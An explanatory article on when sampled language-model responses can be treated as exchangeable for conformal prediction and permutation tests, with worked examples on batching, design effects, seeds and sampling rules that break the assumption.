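# When sampled language-model responses can be treated as exchangeable, and when deployment breaks the assumption

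## What exchangeability means and what depends on it

A sequence of random quantities is exchangeable if reordering the quantities leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This is a weaker condition than being independent and identically distributed, and several methods that attach error rates to language-model output assume it. These methods compute a threshold from past responses and conclude that the next response will fall on the right side of it with, say, 90% probability. That probability is mathematically guaranteed if the past responses and the next one are exchangeable. Otherwise, the software still returns a threshold, but without the guarantee.

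### How one prompt gives many responses

A language model maps text to probabilities. Software cuts the prompt into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model computes a number, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. A token with logit $z_i$ gets the probability

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)},$$

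where $T$ is the temperature, a setting that the user or the provider chooses. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, with logits 2 and 1. At $T=1$ their probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 sharpens them to 0.88 and 0.12, and raising it to 2 flattens them to 0.62 and 0.38. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end of the response. (At temperature zero the formula breaks down, and by convention the software takes the most probable token at every step.)

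Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

A prompt has a distribution of possible responses, and the user reads one draw from it. Often the user has nothing else to go on, because providers sell access to their strongest models through interfaces that hide the exact probabilities. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) works in this setting, using only sampled responses and treating responses under fixed prompts as exchangeable.

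### Exchangeable and i.i.d.

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the standard definition. Random variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are exchangeable if, for every permutation $\sigma$ of the indices,

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_n) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n)}),$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same joint distribution as". An infinite sequence is exchangeable if its first $n$ members are exchangeable for every $n$. For text, which is discrete, the condition comes down to something one can check by hand: any list of values has the same probability in whatever order it appears.

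The more familiar assumption is that the variables are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each follows the same distribution $p$ and knowing some of them does not change the probabilities of the rest. Their joint probability is then the product $p(z_1)p(z_2)\cdots p(z_n)$. Reordering the factors does not change the product, so every i.i.d. sequence is exchangeable.

Exchangeable draws need not be independent. If an urn holds three red marbles and two blue ones, and we draw without replacement, the chance of red then blue is $\frac{3}{5}\cdot\frac{2}{4} = \frac{3}{10}$, and the chance of blue then red is $\frac{2}{5}\cdot\frac{3}{4} = \frac{3}{10}$. Reordering a longer sequence of draws doesn't change its probability either, so the draws are exchangeable. But they are not independent, because the chance that the second marble is red is $\frac{1}{2}$ after a red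 one and $\frac{3}{4}$ after a blue one. An evaluator who picks 200 questions at random from a benchmark of 5,000, without repeats, is sampling in the same way, so the questions are exchangeable but not independent.

Exchangeability requires every member of the sequence to have the same distribution, which rules out any steady trend, but identical distributions are not enough. For example, three responses could each be "yes" or "no" with equal probability, where the second always copies the first and the third is independent of both. The sequence yes, yes, no then has probability $\frac{1}{4}$, while yes, no, yes has probability zero, so the three responses are not exchangeable, even though each pair taken alone is. A cache that sometimes returned the previous response again would break exchangeability in a similar way, and checking that the share of "yes" holds steady over time would not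 reveal it.

Equivalently, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show, a sequence is exchangeable if, for someone who knows its values but not their order, the order is a random shuffle. Shuffling a stored set of responses therefore makes them exchangeable with one another. But the guarantee is about the next response, and shuffling doesn't make that response exchangeable with the stored ones, because a response that arrives next week can't be shuffled into last month's data.

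### De Finetti's theorem and the hidden variable

Exchangeable responses may depend on one another, then, but only in a restricted way. For infinite sequences, a theorem of the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti describes the restriction exactly. He proved it for sequences of zeros and ones, and later authors extended it to very general quantities. Any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves as if someone had drawn a hidden variable $\theta$ once, and had then drawn every member of the sequence independently from a distribution that depends on $\theta$. For discrete values, and for every $n$,

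$$P(Z_1 = z_1, \dots, Z_n = z_n) = \int \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(z_i \mid \theta)\, d\mu(\theta),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the hidden variable. In short, the sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences.

For a language model, $\theta$ could be the prompt. If somebody picks a prompt at random and collects ten responses to it, the responses are independent given the prompt but resemble one another to an observer who does not know the prompt. $\theta$ could also be the model version or the state of the server that handles the requests.

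Suppose a provider runs two versions of a model behind one address, and a coin toss at the start of each session decides which version handles the whole session. The older version answers a certain question correctly 60% of the time and the newer one 90%. The first response is right with probability 0.75. The first two are both right with probability $(0.6^2 + 0.9^2)/2 = 0.585$, a little more than $0.75^2 = 0.5625$. The two responses are not independent, because a right first response raises the chance of a right second one from 0.75 to 0.78. They are still exchangeable, because right then wrong is exactly as likely as wrong then right.

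If the provider tosses a coin for each request to choose between the older and newer versions, the responses are i.i.d. If the older version handles the first hundred requests and the newer one handles the rest, the responses are not exchangeable, because responses 1 and 101 have different distributions. A hidden variable such as the version therefore preserves exchangeability if it stays fixed from the first calibration response through the new one, or if it varies without regard to position in the sequence. An upgrade between calibration and use breaks exchangeability because the version then depends on position.

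De Finetti's theorem requires an infinite sequence. Draws from the five-marble urn are exchangeable, but they are not a mixture of i.i.d. draws. The first four marbles determine the colour of the fifth, and the draws are negatively correlated, which is impossible in an infinite exchangeable sequence. When the observed items are a small part of a much longer exchangeable sequence, a mixture of i.i.d. distributions is a good approximation, by a 1980 result of Persi Diaconis and David Freedman that Angelopoulos and colleagues cite. The most important argument for the guarantees does not use de Finetti's theorem.

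### The rank of a new score

That argument is about the ranks of scores. A score is a function $s$ that assigns each response a number, with larger numbers for more unusual or worse responses. Applying it to $n$ past responses, the calibration set, gives $S_1, \dots, S_n$, and applying it to the new response gives $S_{n+1}$. If the $n+1$ responses are exchangeable and the same fixed function scores all of them, the scores are exchangeable too.

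Suppose for now that no two scores are equal, and sort all $n+1$ of them from smallest to largest. Exactly one score holds rank $k$. By exchangeability, each of the $n+1$ scores has the same chance of being that one, and the chances add up to 1. Hence

$$P(S_{n+1} \text{ has rank } k) = \frac{1}{n+1} \quad\text{and}\quad P(S_{n+1} \text{ has rank at most } k) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

This derivation makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the model, and it does not need $n$ to be large. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025), which applies the method to quantum models, relies on the same step and explains it intuitively by noting that the new point has no special status among the calibration points.

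The argument does require that the analyst not change the score after seeing the calibration data. An analyst who tries two scores on the calibration set and keeps the better one has tailored the score to the calibration responses but not to the new one. The new response's score can then no longer be treated as exchangeable with the calibration scores, even if the responses themselves are exchangeable.

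### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the rank argument into a threshold. In its commonest form, split conformal prediction, the analyst uses one set of data to construct the score and a separate set to calibrate it. The procedure is short:

1. Choose a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, for instance 0.1.
2. Compute the scores of the $n$ calibration items.
3. Set $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, rounding up to a whole number, and take the $k$-th smallest calibration score as the threshold $\hat q$.
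4. Accept a new item if its score is at most $\hat q$.

The threshold comes from the $n$ old scores, whereas the rank argument concerns all $n+1$. The two fit together because, without ties, a new score is at most the $k$-th smallest old score exactly when fewer than $k$ old scores lie below it, which is to say when its rank among all $n+1$ is at most $k$. The probability of acceptance, or coverage, is therefore

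$$P(S_{n+1} \le \hat q) = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, then $(19+1)\times 0.9 = 18$, so the threshold is the 18th smallest of the 19 calibration scores. A new score is equally likely to hold any of 20 ranks, and the first 18 lead to acceptance, so coverage is $18/20$, or exactly 90%.

Without the added 1 in the formula, coverage can fall short of the target. With 20 calibration scores and a 90% target, we might use the 18th smallest score as the threshold, since 18 is 90% of 20, but that gives coverage of only $18/21$, about 85.7%. The formula gives the 19th smallest, with coverage of $19/21$, about 90.5%. With fewer than nine scores and $\alpha = 0.1$, $k$ is larger than $n$, so there is no $k$-th smallest score and the only valid threshold is infinity. The method then accepts everything, which satisfies the guarantee but makes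 the method useless in practice.

If the scores have no ties, rounding up raises coverage only slightly above the target. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the matching upper bound, which is $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$. Ties are common with language models, because a model that answers a short question will often produce the same words twice, and identical responses usually get identical scores. The lower bound still holds when there are ties, but the upper bound is no longer guaranteed. For example, if every response gets the same score, the method accepts all of them and coverage is 100%.

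### What 90% coverage leaves open

The 90% guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over calibration sets and new cases. A conditional guarantee, which is harder to get, would hold for a particular calibration set, prompt, or group of prompts.

An analyst normally has only one calibration set and uses its threshold repeatedly. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, if the data are i.i.d. and the scores have no ties, the long-run coverage of a threshold from 19 calibration scores follows a Beta(18, 2) distribution. Its mean is the target, 0.9, but its standard deviation is about 0.065, and roughly one calibration set in twelve leads to long-run coverage below 80%. With 999 calibration scores the standard deviation drops below 0.01, which is a good reason to collect more than the minimum. This improvement depends on the i.i.d. assumption, since exchangeability alone does not ensure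 that coverage settles near the target as the calibration set grows.

Average coverage can hide large differences between prompts. Suppose that 80% of prompts are easy and have 97.5% coverage, while the other 20% are hard and have 60% coverage. The average is 90%, so the guarantee holds, but someone who asks only hard questions gets 60%. If the analyst can define the groups in advance, they can compute a separate threshold for each group from its own calibration items. Exchangeability is then enough to give 90% coverage within every group. Each group needs at least nine calibration items at this 10% error rate.

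Guaranteeing coverage for every individual prompt does not work. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when inputs vary continuously, any method that achieves coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data, must include each possible answer with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.1$, that is no better than accepting everything at random 90% of the time. The theorem does not apply directly to prompts, which are discrete strings of text, but the practical obstacle is much the same because most new prompts appear nowhere in the calibration set and so have no data to calibrate on.

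The coverage guarantee depends on what the calibration items are. In the textbook case, each item is a question together with its correct answer. The set contains every candidate answer whose score is at most $\hat q$, and the guarantee is that the correct answer to a new question is in the set with 90% probability. Without correct answers to calibrate on, the items are the model's own responses, and the guarantee is only that the next response will be typical of them, whether or not it is correct.

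The score that Pang and colleagues use makes the difference easy to see. They convert each of $n$ responses into a vector of length one that represents its meaning, and measure how far response $i$ agrees with the rest by

$$e_i = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} \cos^2\theta_{ij}\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the vectors of responses $i$ and $j$. The atypicality score is $1 - e_i/\sqrt{n}$. Imagine ten responses to a question about a date, nine with identical vectors and a tenth at right angles to them. Each of the nine scores about 0.05, and the odd one out scores about 0.68. If the model has learned a wrong date and repeats it nine times, the one correct response is the first that a threshold would reject. Pang and colleagues do not confuse the two: they measure factual accuracy separately, by comparison with reference answers, and link it to the agreement score in a further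 calibration step. Because their score depends on the other responses, they also need more than the simple argument above, and they assume what they call batch exchangeability, which concerns whole groups of responses as well as the responses within each group.

### Permutation tests

Permutation tests also rely on exchangeability, but they test it as a hypothesis, whereas conformal prediction assumes it to derive a guarantee.

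Suppose that an analyst has three scores from last week and three from this week, and suspects that scores have gone up. If all six are exchangeable, the labels "last week" and "this week" are arbitrary, and each of the 20 ways to pick three scores out of six was equally likely to produce this week's group. If this week's scores turn out to be the three highest, only one of the 20 ways gives a difference in means that large, and the p-value is $1/20$. With more data there are too many arrangements to list, so the analyst draws $M$ random shuffles and computes

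$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles with a difference at least as large as the observed one}\}}{1 + M}.$$

Under exchangeability, the probability that the permutation p-value $p$ is at most $\tau$ is itself at most $\tau$, for any level $\tau$ and any statistic the analyst chose beforehand. Without the 1 added to both the numerator and the denominator, $p$ could be zero, which no finite number of shuffles can justify.

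Conformal prediction is a permutation test in which the second group has a single member. Angelopoulos and colleagues define the conformal p-value of a new item as the share of all $n+1$ scores, including the item's own, that are at least as large as the item's score. The method accepts the item when this share exceeds $\alpha$. With 19 calibration scores and $\alpha = 0.1$, an item with the third-highest of the 20 scores has a p-value of $3/20$ and passes, while an item with the second-highest or highest score has a p-value of $2/20$ or $1/20$ and fails. A rejected response may be one of the unusual 10% that a sound system produces anyway, or the system may have changed since calibration, and the analyst cannot tell which from a single score.

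## Choosing the unit: one prompt, many prompts, or batches of responses

"Responses under fixed prompts" can describe three ways of collecting data. An analyst may send a single prompt many times, draw prompts at random from some source and sample responses to each, or use a fixed list of different prompts. Repeated responses to a single prompt can be i.i.d. Randomly drawn prompts are exchangeable if each prompt and its responses are treated as a single unit. With a fixed list, responses to one prompt are generally not exchangeable with responses to another.

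Suppose a model answers an easy prompt correctly 90% of the time and a hard prompt 10% of the time, separate calls are independent, and nobody changes the system between calls.

### One prompt, sampled repeatedly

If the analyst sends only the easy prompt, the responses are i.i.d., because the calls are independent and every response follows the same distribution. Success followed by failure has probability $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$, and so does failure followed by success. As long as the system does not change, a future response to the same prompt belongs to the same i.i.d. sequence, so the rank argument applies with single responses as the units.

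The resulting guarantee covers only that prompt. A thousand responses to the easy prompt give no information about responses to the hard one, or about how much prompts differ from one another, since estimating that difference takes at least two prompts.

Pang and colleagues use this design in their first experiment, where they split the pool of answers to each question into calibration and test answers. Each pool contained model output, but a program had filled between 25% and 40% of it with noise such as gibberish, off-topic text and fabricated citations. A random split makes the calibration and test answers exchangeable regardless of what is in the pool. But the next answer from the model alone would not be exchangeable with those in the pool, because it could never come from the noise program.

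### Prompts drawn at random

Now suppose that the analyst tosses a fair coin to choose between the two prompts and sends the chosen one twice. The probability of success followed by failure is

$$\tfrac12(0.9 \times 0.1) + \tfrac12(0.1 \times 0.9) = 0.09,$$

and the reverse order has the same probability, so the two responses are exchangeable. They are far from independent, though. Both are correct with probability $\tfrac12(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.41$, whereas two independent responses with the same overall success rate of 0.5 would both be correct with probability 0.25. The covariance is $0.41 - 0.25 = 0.16$, the variance of a single response is 0.25, and the correlation is therefore $0.16/0.25 = 0.64$.

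The prompt is the hidden variable. After one success, the chance that the coin selected the easy prompt rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of a second success rises from 0.5 to 0.82. The same responses are therefore strongly correlated in a study of prompts in general, even though they are independent in a study of one prompt.

If the analyst tosses the coin again for each new prompt and collects two responses every time, the pairs are exchangeable but the individual responses are not. With two prompts, the sequence success, success, failure, failure has probability $0.41 \times 0.41 \approx 0.168$, while success, failure, success, failure has probability $0.09 \times 0.09 \approx 0.008$. The first sequence is about twenty times as likely, even though both contain the same four values. Swapping the two whole pairs never changes the probability, so the unit is the prompt together with all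 its responses.

### A fixed list of different prompts

With a fixed list, the analyst always sends the easy prompt first, which has success probability 0.9, and the hard one second, which has success probability 0.1. The responses are independent but not exchangeable, because success followed by failure has probability $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, while failure followed by success has probability $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$. Collecting a batch of responses to each prompt gives exchangeable responses within each batch, but the batches themselves are still not exchangeable, because two responses are both successes with probability 0.81 in the first batch and 0.01 in the second.

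Exchangeable responses must have the same distribution, which is easy to overlook if one thinks of exchangeability as a lack of interference. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of models that grade text, assumes exchangeability across pairs of prompt and evaluation task because "different pairs should not interfere with each other". That is a reason to expect independence, but responses to easy and hard prompts can be independent and still have very different distributions. Selecting the pairs at random would give them a common distribution.

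The analyst can provide some of that randomness by choosing the test prompt at random from the list and calibrating on the rest. The test prompt is then exchangeable with the others, and the guarantee applies to a random member of the list. In their second experiment, Pang and colleagues hold out one question at a time and calibrate on the others. Averaging over all the held-out questions is equivalent to picking one at random. Coverage near the target in such a test is a check on the method, but it is weak evidence about a prompt from outside the list. For the result to carry over to future prompts, the list itself has to be a random sample from their source, or close to one, and real users often send a different mix.

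### Hierarchical and batch exchangeability

Statisticians met this structure long before language models, for instance in data on children from several classrooms, where children in the same classroom resemble one another. Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, give a definition that fits it. Let $\tilde Z_k = (Z_{k,1}, \dots, Z_{k,N_k})$ be the $k$-th group of observations, with $K$ groups for training and calibration and one new group. The groups satisfy hierarchical exchangeability if two conditions hold. First, for every permutation $\sigma$ of the groups,

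$$(\tilde Z_1, \dots, \tilde Z_{K+1}) \overset{d}{=} (\tilde Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, \tilde Z_{\sigma(K+1)}).$$

Second, for every group $k$, every possible size $m$ of that group and every permutation $\sigma$ of its $m$ members,

$$(\tilde Z_1, \dots, \tilde Z_k, \dots, \tilde Z_{K+1}) \overset{d}{=} (\tilde Z_1, \dots, (\tilde Z_{k,\sigma(1)}, \dots, \tilde Z_{k,\sigma(m)}), \dots, \tilde Z_{K+1})$$

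given that the group has $m$ members. In words, one may reorder whole groups, and one may reorder the members of a group, but one may not move a member from one group to another. If every group has a single member, the definition reduces to ordinary exchangeability.

Repeated sampling of language models matches what Lee and colleagues call repeated measurements. In the simplest version every group has $N$ members, and independently for each $k$,

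$$X_k \sim P_X, \qquad Y_{k,1}, \dots, Y_{k,N} \mid X_k \overset{\text{iid}}{\sim} P_{Y \mid X}.$$

For a language model, $X_k$ is the prompt, $P_X$ is the distribution the prompts are drawn from, and $P_{Y\mid X}$ is the model's distribution of responses to a given prompt. In the coin-toss example, $P_X$ gives the easy and hard prompts probability one half each. The new case is a fresh prompt with one response.

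Ordinary split conformal prediction has no guarantee here if the analyst pools all the responses and counts each as a separate calibration item. The analyst can fix this by picking one response at random from each calibration group, a method that Lee and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Dunn and others. The selected responses and the new one are then exchangeable in the ordinary sense. But this throws away most of the data and makes the threshold more variable, so methods that use every response and give each prompt equal total weight are attractive.

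Groups may vary in size, but the size is part of the group, so the rule that determines it matters. If an analyst samples each prompt until the first success, the success always comes last, as in failure, failure, success. Moving the success earlier gives a sequence that this procedure could never produce, so the responses within a group are not exchangeable, even though every call was independent. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem with group size. If a fixed number of observations from the new group is already available, but the sizes of the older groups arose in some other way, the groups may not be exchangeable. The paper's remedy is to randomly choose an older group with more members than the new group has so far, assign its size to the new group, and drop that older group from calibration.

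Pang and colleagues use a closely related definition, which they call batch exchangeability. They divide the responses into $J+1$ batches of equal size and assume that the batches are i.i.d. and that the responses within each batch are exchangeable. They note that the within-batch condition is also called partial exchangeability, which they trace to de Finetti.

When groups are the same size, Pang and colleagues' assumption implies hierarchical exchangeability as Lee and colleagues define it, but the reverse is not true. For example, if a single coin toss decides which model version is used for an entire study, including the new batch, the batches are exchangeable but not independent. They satisfy Lee and colleagues' definition but violate Pang and colleagues' assumption as worded. This violation does little harm, because the proof of Pang and colleagues' basic coverage theorem also works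 under hierarchical exchangeability, and their theorem on choosing a filter for whole batches assumes only that the batches are exchangeable.

Within a batch, exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the i.i.d. sampling of the repeated-measurements model, and their experiments show why that can be useful. For one dataset, they assembled 100 answers per question, 40% of them noise. If exactly 40 of every 100 answers are noise and the order is random, the answers in a batch are exchangeable but not independent, like draws from the urn.

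### When "fixed prompts" is the right description

In their background section, before introducing batches, Pang and colleagues pair responses $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$ with fixed prompts $X_1, \dots, X_n$ and treat the responses as exchangeable. This assumption is justified if all the $X_i$ are the same prompt and the responses come from independent calls to an unchanged system.

The description can also work for different prompts drawn at random from a common source, with one response to each. "Fixed" must then mean only that the analyst leaves each prompt as it was drawn, not that the probabilities are conditional on the particular prompts drawn. If we condition on the easy prompt coming first and the hard one second, the probabilities are again 0.81 and 0.01, because conditioning removes the randomness that made the responses exchangeable. The 90% in the guarantee is an average over the draw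 of the prompts. With several responses per prompt, single responses are not exchangeable even when we average over that draw, so the analyst needs the batch assumption that Pang and colleagues adopt for the rest of their paper.

Responses to a fixed list of different prompts are generally not exchangeable. Conformal prediction can still work if the score has the same distribution under every prompt, because it requires the scores, rather than the text, to be exchangeable. But the distribution of a score that measures how scattered or accurate the answers are will usually differ between prompts, since some questions have one short answer and others have many. An analyst can still calibrate separately for each prompt on the list, as for any group defined in advance.

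### From exchangeable prompts to exchangeable batches

When the prompts come from a common source, the exchangeability of the batches need not be a separate assumption. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, derive it from two simpler ones. They assume that the calibration prompts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and the test prompt $x_{n+1}$ are exchangeable, and that, given the prompts, the model draws $M$ responses to each one independently from $p(\cdot \mid x_i)$. Write $T_i = (y_{i1}, \dots, y_{iM})$ for the responses to prompt $i$. The joint probability of all the prompts and responses is then

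$$P(x_1, \dots, x_{n+1}) \prod_{i=1}^{n+1} \prod_{j=1}^{M} p(y_{ij} \mid x_i).$$

Reordering the pairs $(x_i, T_i)$ doesn't change the first factor, because the prompts are exchangeable, or the product, because it contains the same terms in a different order. So the pairs are exchangeable. The product stays the same only because the same function $p$ appears for every prompt, including the test prompt, so a model upgrade just before the test prompt would invalidate this step.

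Emmenegger and colleagues had the model write 20 biographies of each of 682 people and 20 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. They then repeatedly set aside 50 people or problems at random as the test set and calibrated on the rest. Their calibration rule includes a correction of $1/(n+1)$ for the unseen test case, where $n$ is the number of calibration prompts. For the biographies that is $1/633$, although the calibration set holds 12,640 responses. Extra responses provide more information about each prompt but do not increase the number of exchangeable units.

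*Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) gives a variant of the derivation that also covers random steps after the response, such as extracting an answer from the text or scoring it with a randomized procedure. It attaches to each question and its correct answer a variable $U_i$ for all the randomness used on that example. If the question-answer pairs are exchangeable and the same random procedure runs independently on each, then the triples of question, answer and $U_i$ are exchangeable. Each score is a fixed function of its triple, so the scores are exchangeable too.

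Independence between prompts is an assumption about the serving system, and it can fail. *Conformal Cascade* (2026), which uses repeated draws to build scores for systems with several tiers of models, gives two causes: production servers sometimes share cached computations between queries they process together, and some reuse the same random seed. If a single seed affects all calibration prompts and the test prompt in the same way, it is another shared hidden variable, and the scores remain exchangeable. The scores are generally not exchangeable if the calibration prompts share a seed and the test prompt gets a different one.

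### How much information a batch carries

Exchangeability of the batches does not settle how precise an estimate from them will be. For the average success rate, the usual measure is the design effect, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) takes from a 1965 work on survey sampling by Leslie Kish. It is the actual variance of an estimate divided by the variance that the same number of independent observations would give. With $B$ responses to each prompt, it is approximately

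$$1 + \rho(B-1), \qquad \rho = \frac{\text{variance between prompts}}{\text{variance between prompts} + \text{variance within prompts}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the intraclass correlation, the correlation between two responses to the same prompt. In the example, the success rates 0.9 and 0.1 have a variance of 0.16 around their mean, and the responses to either prompt have a variance of 0.09, so $\rho = 0.16/(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.64$, as before.

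Suppose an analyst draws ten prompts from a source in which half the prompts are like the easy one and half like the hard one, and collects ten responses to each. The design effect is $1 + 0.64 \times 9 = 6.76$, so the 100 responses carry about as much information on the average success rate as $100/6.76 \approx 15$ independent ones. The standard error is 0.13, rather than the 0.05 a naive calculation would give, mostly because the mix of easy and hard prompts varies by chance from one draw to another. In about one study in nine, at least eight of the ten prompts will be of the same kind, and the measured success rate will tend to be at least 0.74 or at most 0.26, when the true average is 0.5.

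Sampling more responses to the same prompts adds little information. The effective number of responses per prompt cannot exceed $1/\rho$, which is about 1.56 here, so ten prompts are equivalent to fewer than 16 independent responses however often the analyst samples them. Spreading the same 100 responses over 20 prompts raises the effective total to about 28, and sending 100 different prompts once each raises it to 100.

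Published studies report correlations in the same range. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines whom language models name in their answers, collected 20 responses to each of 120 prompts, five from each of four models. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the 2,400 responses were equivalent to 407 independent ones. Repeated ratings of the same item are often more strongly correlated. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item of a benchmark ten times. The correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 depending on the model and the prompt, so the ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones.

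The correction depends on the estimate of $\rho$, and ten prompts provide little data for estimating it. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites earlier statistical work showing that standard errors that allow for clustering are too small when there are few clusters. Even after the correction, the ten-prompt study could look more precise than it is.

The design-effect correction does not suit every question. If the analyst wants the average success rate on exactly these ten prompts, variation between the prompts is not a source of error, and the same 100 responses give a standard error of 0.03, compared with 0.13 for a broader population of similar prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separates these two aims. As the trade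 news site Executive Gov summarizes the distinction, benchmark accuracy refers to a fixed set of questions and generalized accuracy to a broader population of similar ones. When models are compared on the same prompts, as in *Who Gets Named*, differences in difficulty affect all the models and largely cancel, so applying the design effect would make the comparison look less precise than it is.

A safety test that counts only prompts can leave the rate of bad responses unknown. In one test examined in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), the developer sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four problem cases, counted by prompt. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that cause trouble. But users receive individual responses, and the developer did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were bad. It reported only that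 about half the responses were bad in one of the four cases. If a single bad response was enough to count a prompt, the total number of bad responses could be anywhere from about 5 to about 18.

Sometimes even the prompt is too small a unit. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, contains about 45 question variants for each underlying rule. Averaged over 30 models, the correlation between answers to variants of the same rule is 0.896. This gives a design effect of about 40, so the benchmark provides about as much information as 130 independent questions. Once this correlation is taken into account, the margin of error around an accuracy of 75% grows from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Red-team prompts written from a few templates are clustered in the same way. If future questions will be new variants of the same rules in the same proportions, randomly chosen questions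 can serve as the units. If they will come from rules not in the benchmark, the rule is the unit, and the analyst has to argue that the new rules are exchangeable with the old ones.

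## Drawing repeated responses to the same prompt

Responses to one prompt are exchangeable if their order carries no information. Separate calls to an unchanged system usually meet this condition, but software defaults, cost-saving shortcuts and the server can all undermine it.

### Separate calls and their seeds

The randomness in a response comes from a pseudo-random number generator, a program that expands a seed (a starting number) into a stream of numbers that look random. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives two correct descriptions of a response. Before the generator's state $R$ is fixed, the response is a random draw, $Y \sim p(\cdot \mid x)$. Once $R$ is fixed, along with the model, the prompt, the decoding settings and the numerical environment, the response is a function of its inputs, $Y = f(x, R)$. Repeated calls therefore behave like independent draws only if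 their generator states do. Choosing a fresh random seed for every call achieves this.

Some serving software uses a fixed sampling seed unless the user sets one. SGLang, an open-source program for running language models on a server, has a mode for reproducible output in which the seed defaults to 42, so the same request at temperature 0.8 returns the same response every time. In the current version of vLLM, a similar program, the seed defaults to 0, so results stay the same from one run to the next even at temperatures above zero. An analyst who reruns a script to double the sample may collect the same responses twice.

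Counting copies as new data can invalidate a threshold. If an analyst has five different responses, each repeated 20 times, and treats them as 100 calibration items, the formula for a 90% target selects the 91st smallest score, which is the largest of the five distinct scores. If distinct responses never tie, a fresh response scores at or below this threshold with probability $5/6$, or about 83%. With 100 copies of a single response, coverage would be only 50%. If the analyst had removed the copies, the formula would have returned an infinite threshold, because five scores are too few for a finite threshold to guarantee 90% coverage.

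At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token, so an ideal server returns the same response every time it gets the same prompt. These responses are exchangeable, since swapping identical items changes nothing. But in a study of many prompts, the variance within each prompt is zero and the intraclass correlation is 1, so 20 responses to a prompt provide no more information than one.

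### Several answers from one call

Asking for ten answers in one call is cheaper than making ten calls, but the model generates each answer after reading the ones before it. For two answers,

$$p(a_1, a_2 \mid x) = p(a_1 \mid x)\, p(a_2 \mid x, a_1),$$

and nothing makes this product the same when the answers trade places. Suppose a model must name two different primary colours from red and blue, and starts with red 80% of the time. Red then blue has probability 0.8, and blue then red has probability 0.2.

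When a model lists random numbers, a number's position in the list can strongly affect its value. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes prompts that ask for 1,024 random values in a single response. In some lists the values repeated every ten places, and lists meant to follow a Gaussian distribution always began with numbers from a very small range.

Such lists can still match the requested distribution better than separate calls do. For the uniform distribution, *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) reports a distance from the target of about 0.01 when models produced many values in one response and about 0.15 when each value came from its own request. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) finds the same pattern for Llama 3.1 8B, and finds that values in the same list are highly correlated with their neighbours. Someone who needs random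 numbers might reasonably prefer the list, but exchangeability does not require the model to match any target. Separate calls that return 7 far too often still give i.i.d. draws from the model's own distribution. Because the two ways of asking produce different distributions, a threshold calibrated on items from lists may not hold for answers requested one at a time.

The same problem arises in a continuing conversation, where earlier answers stay in the context, and in systems that store memories between conversations. Hydari and Iqbal point out that in such cases the analyst has not repeated the call under the same conditions, even if the visible request is identical.

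Beam search also returns several responses from one call, but it does not sample them. At every step it extends a fixed number of partial texts and keeps the most probable extensions, then returns the finished texts in order of probability. If the best two have probabilities 0.05 and 0.03, the first always precedes the second, so the responses are not exchangeable in the order returned. Shuffling the list makes its members exchangeable with each other, but not with an ordinary sampled response, which can be a text that beam search never returns. Running the search again on the same prompt gives the same list, so collecting more data requires more prompts, and each prompt's list counts as one unit.

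### Stopping and selection rules

Sampling until the first acceptable response always puts that response last, so the responses in such a run are not exchangeable. If each response is acceptable with probability 0.3, the first is acceptable in 30% of runs and the last in all of them.

Such runs can also bias an average. A run that stops at the $n$-th response contains one success, so its success rate is $1/n$. If the analyst gives every run equal weight, the expected result is

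$$\sum_{n \ge 1} \frac{1}{n}\,(0.3)(0.7)^{n-1} = \frac{0.3}{0.7}\ln\frac{1}{0.3} \approx 0.52,$$

although the true rate is 0.3. Giving every prompt equal total weight is a sensible way to handle batches of different sizes, but it fails here because the outcomes determine the sizes.

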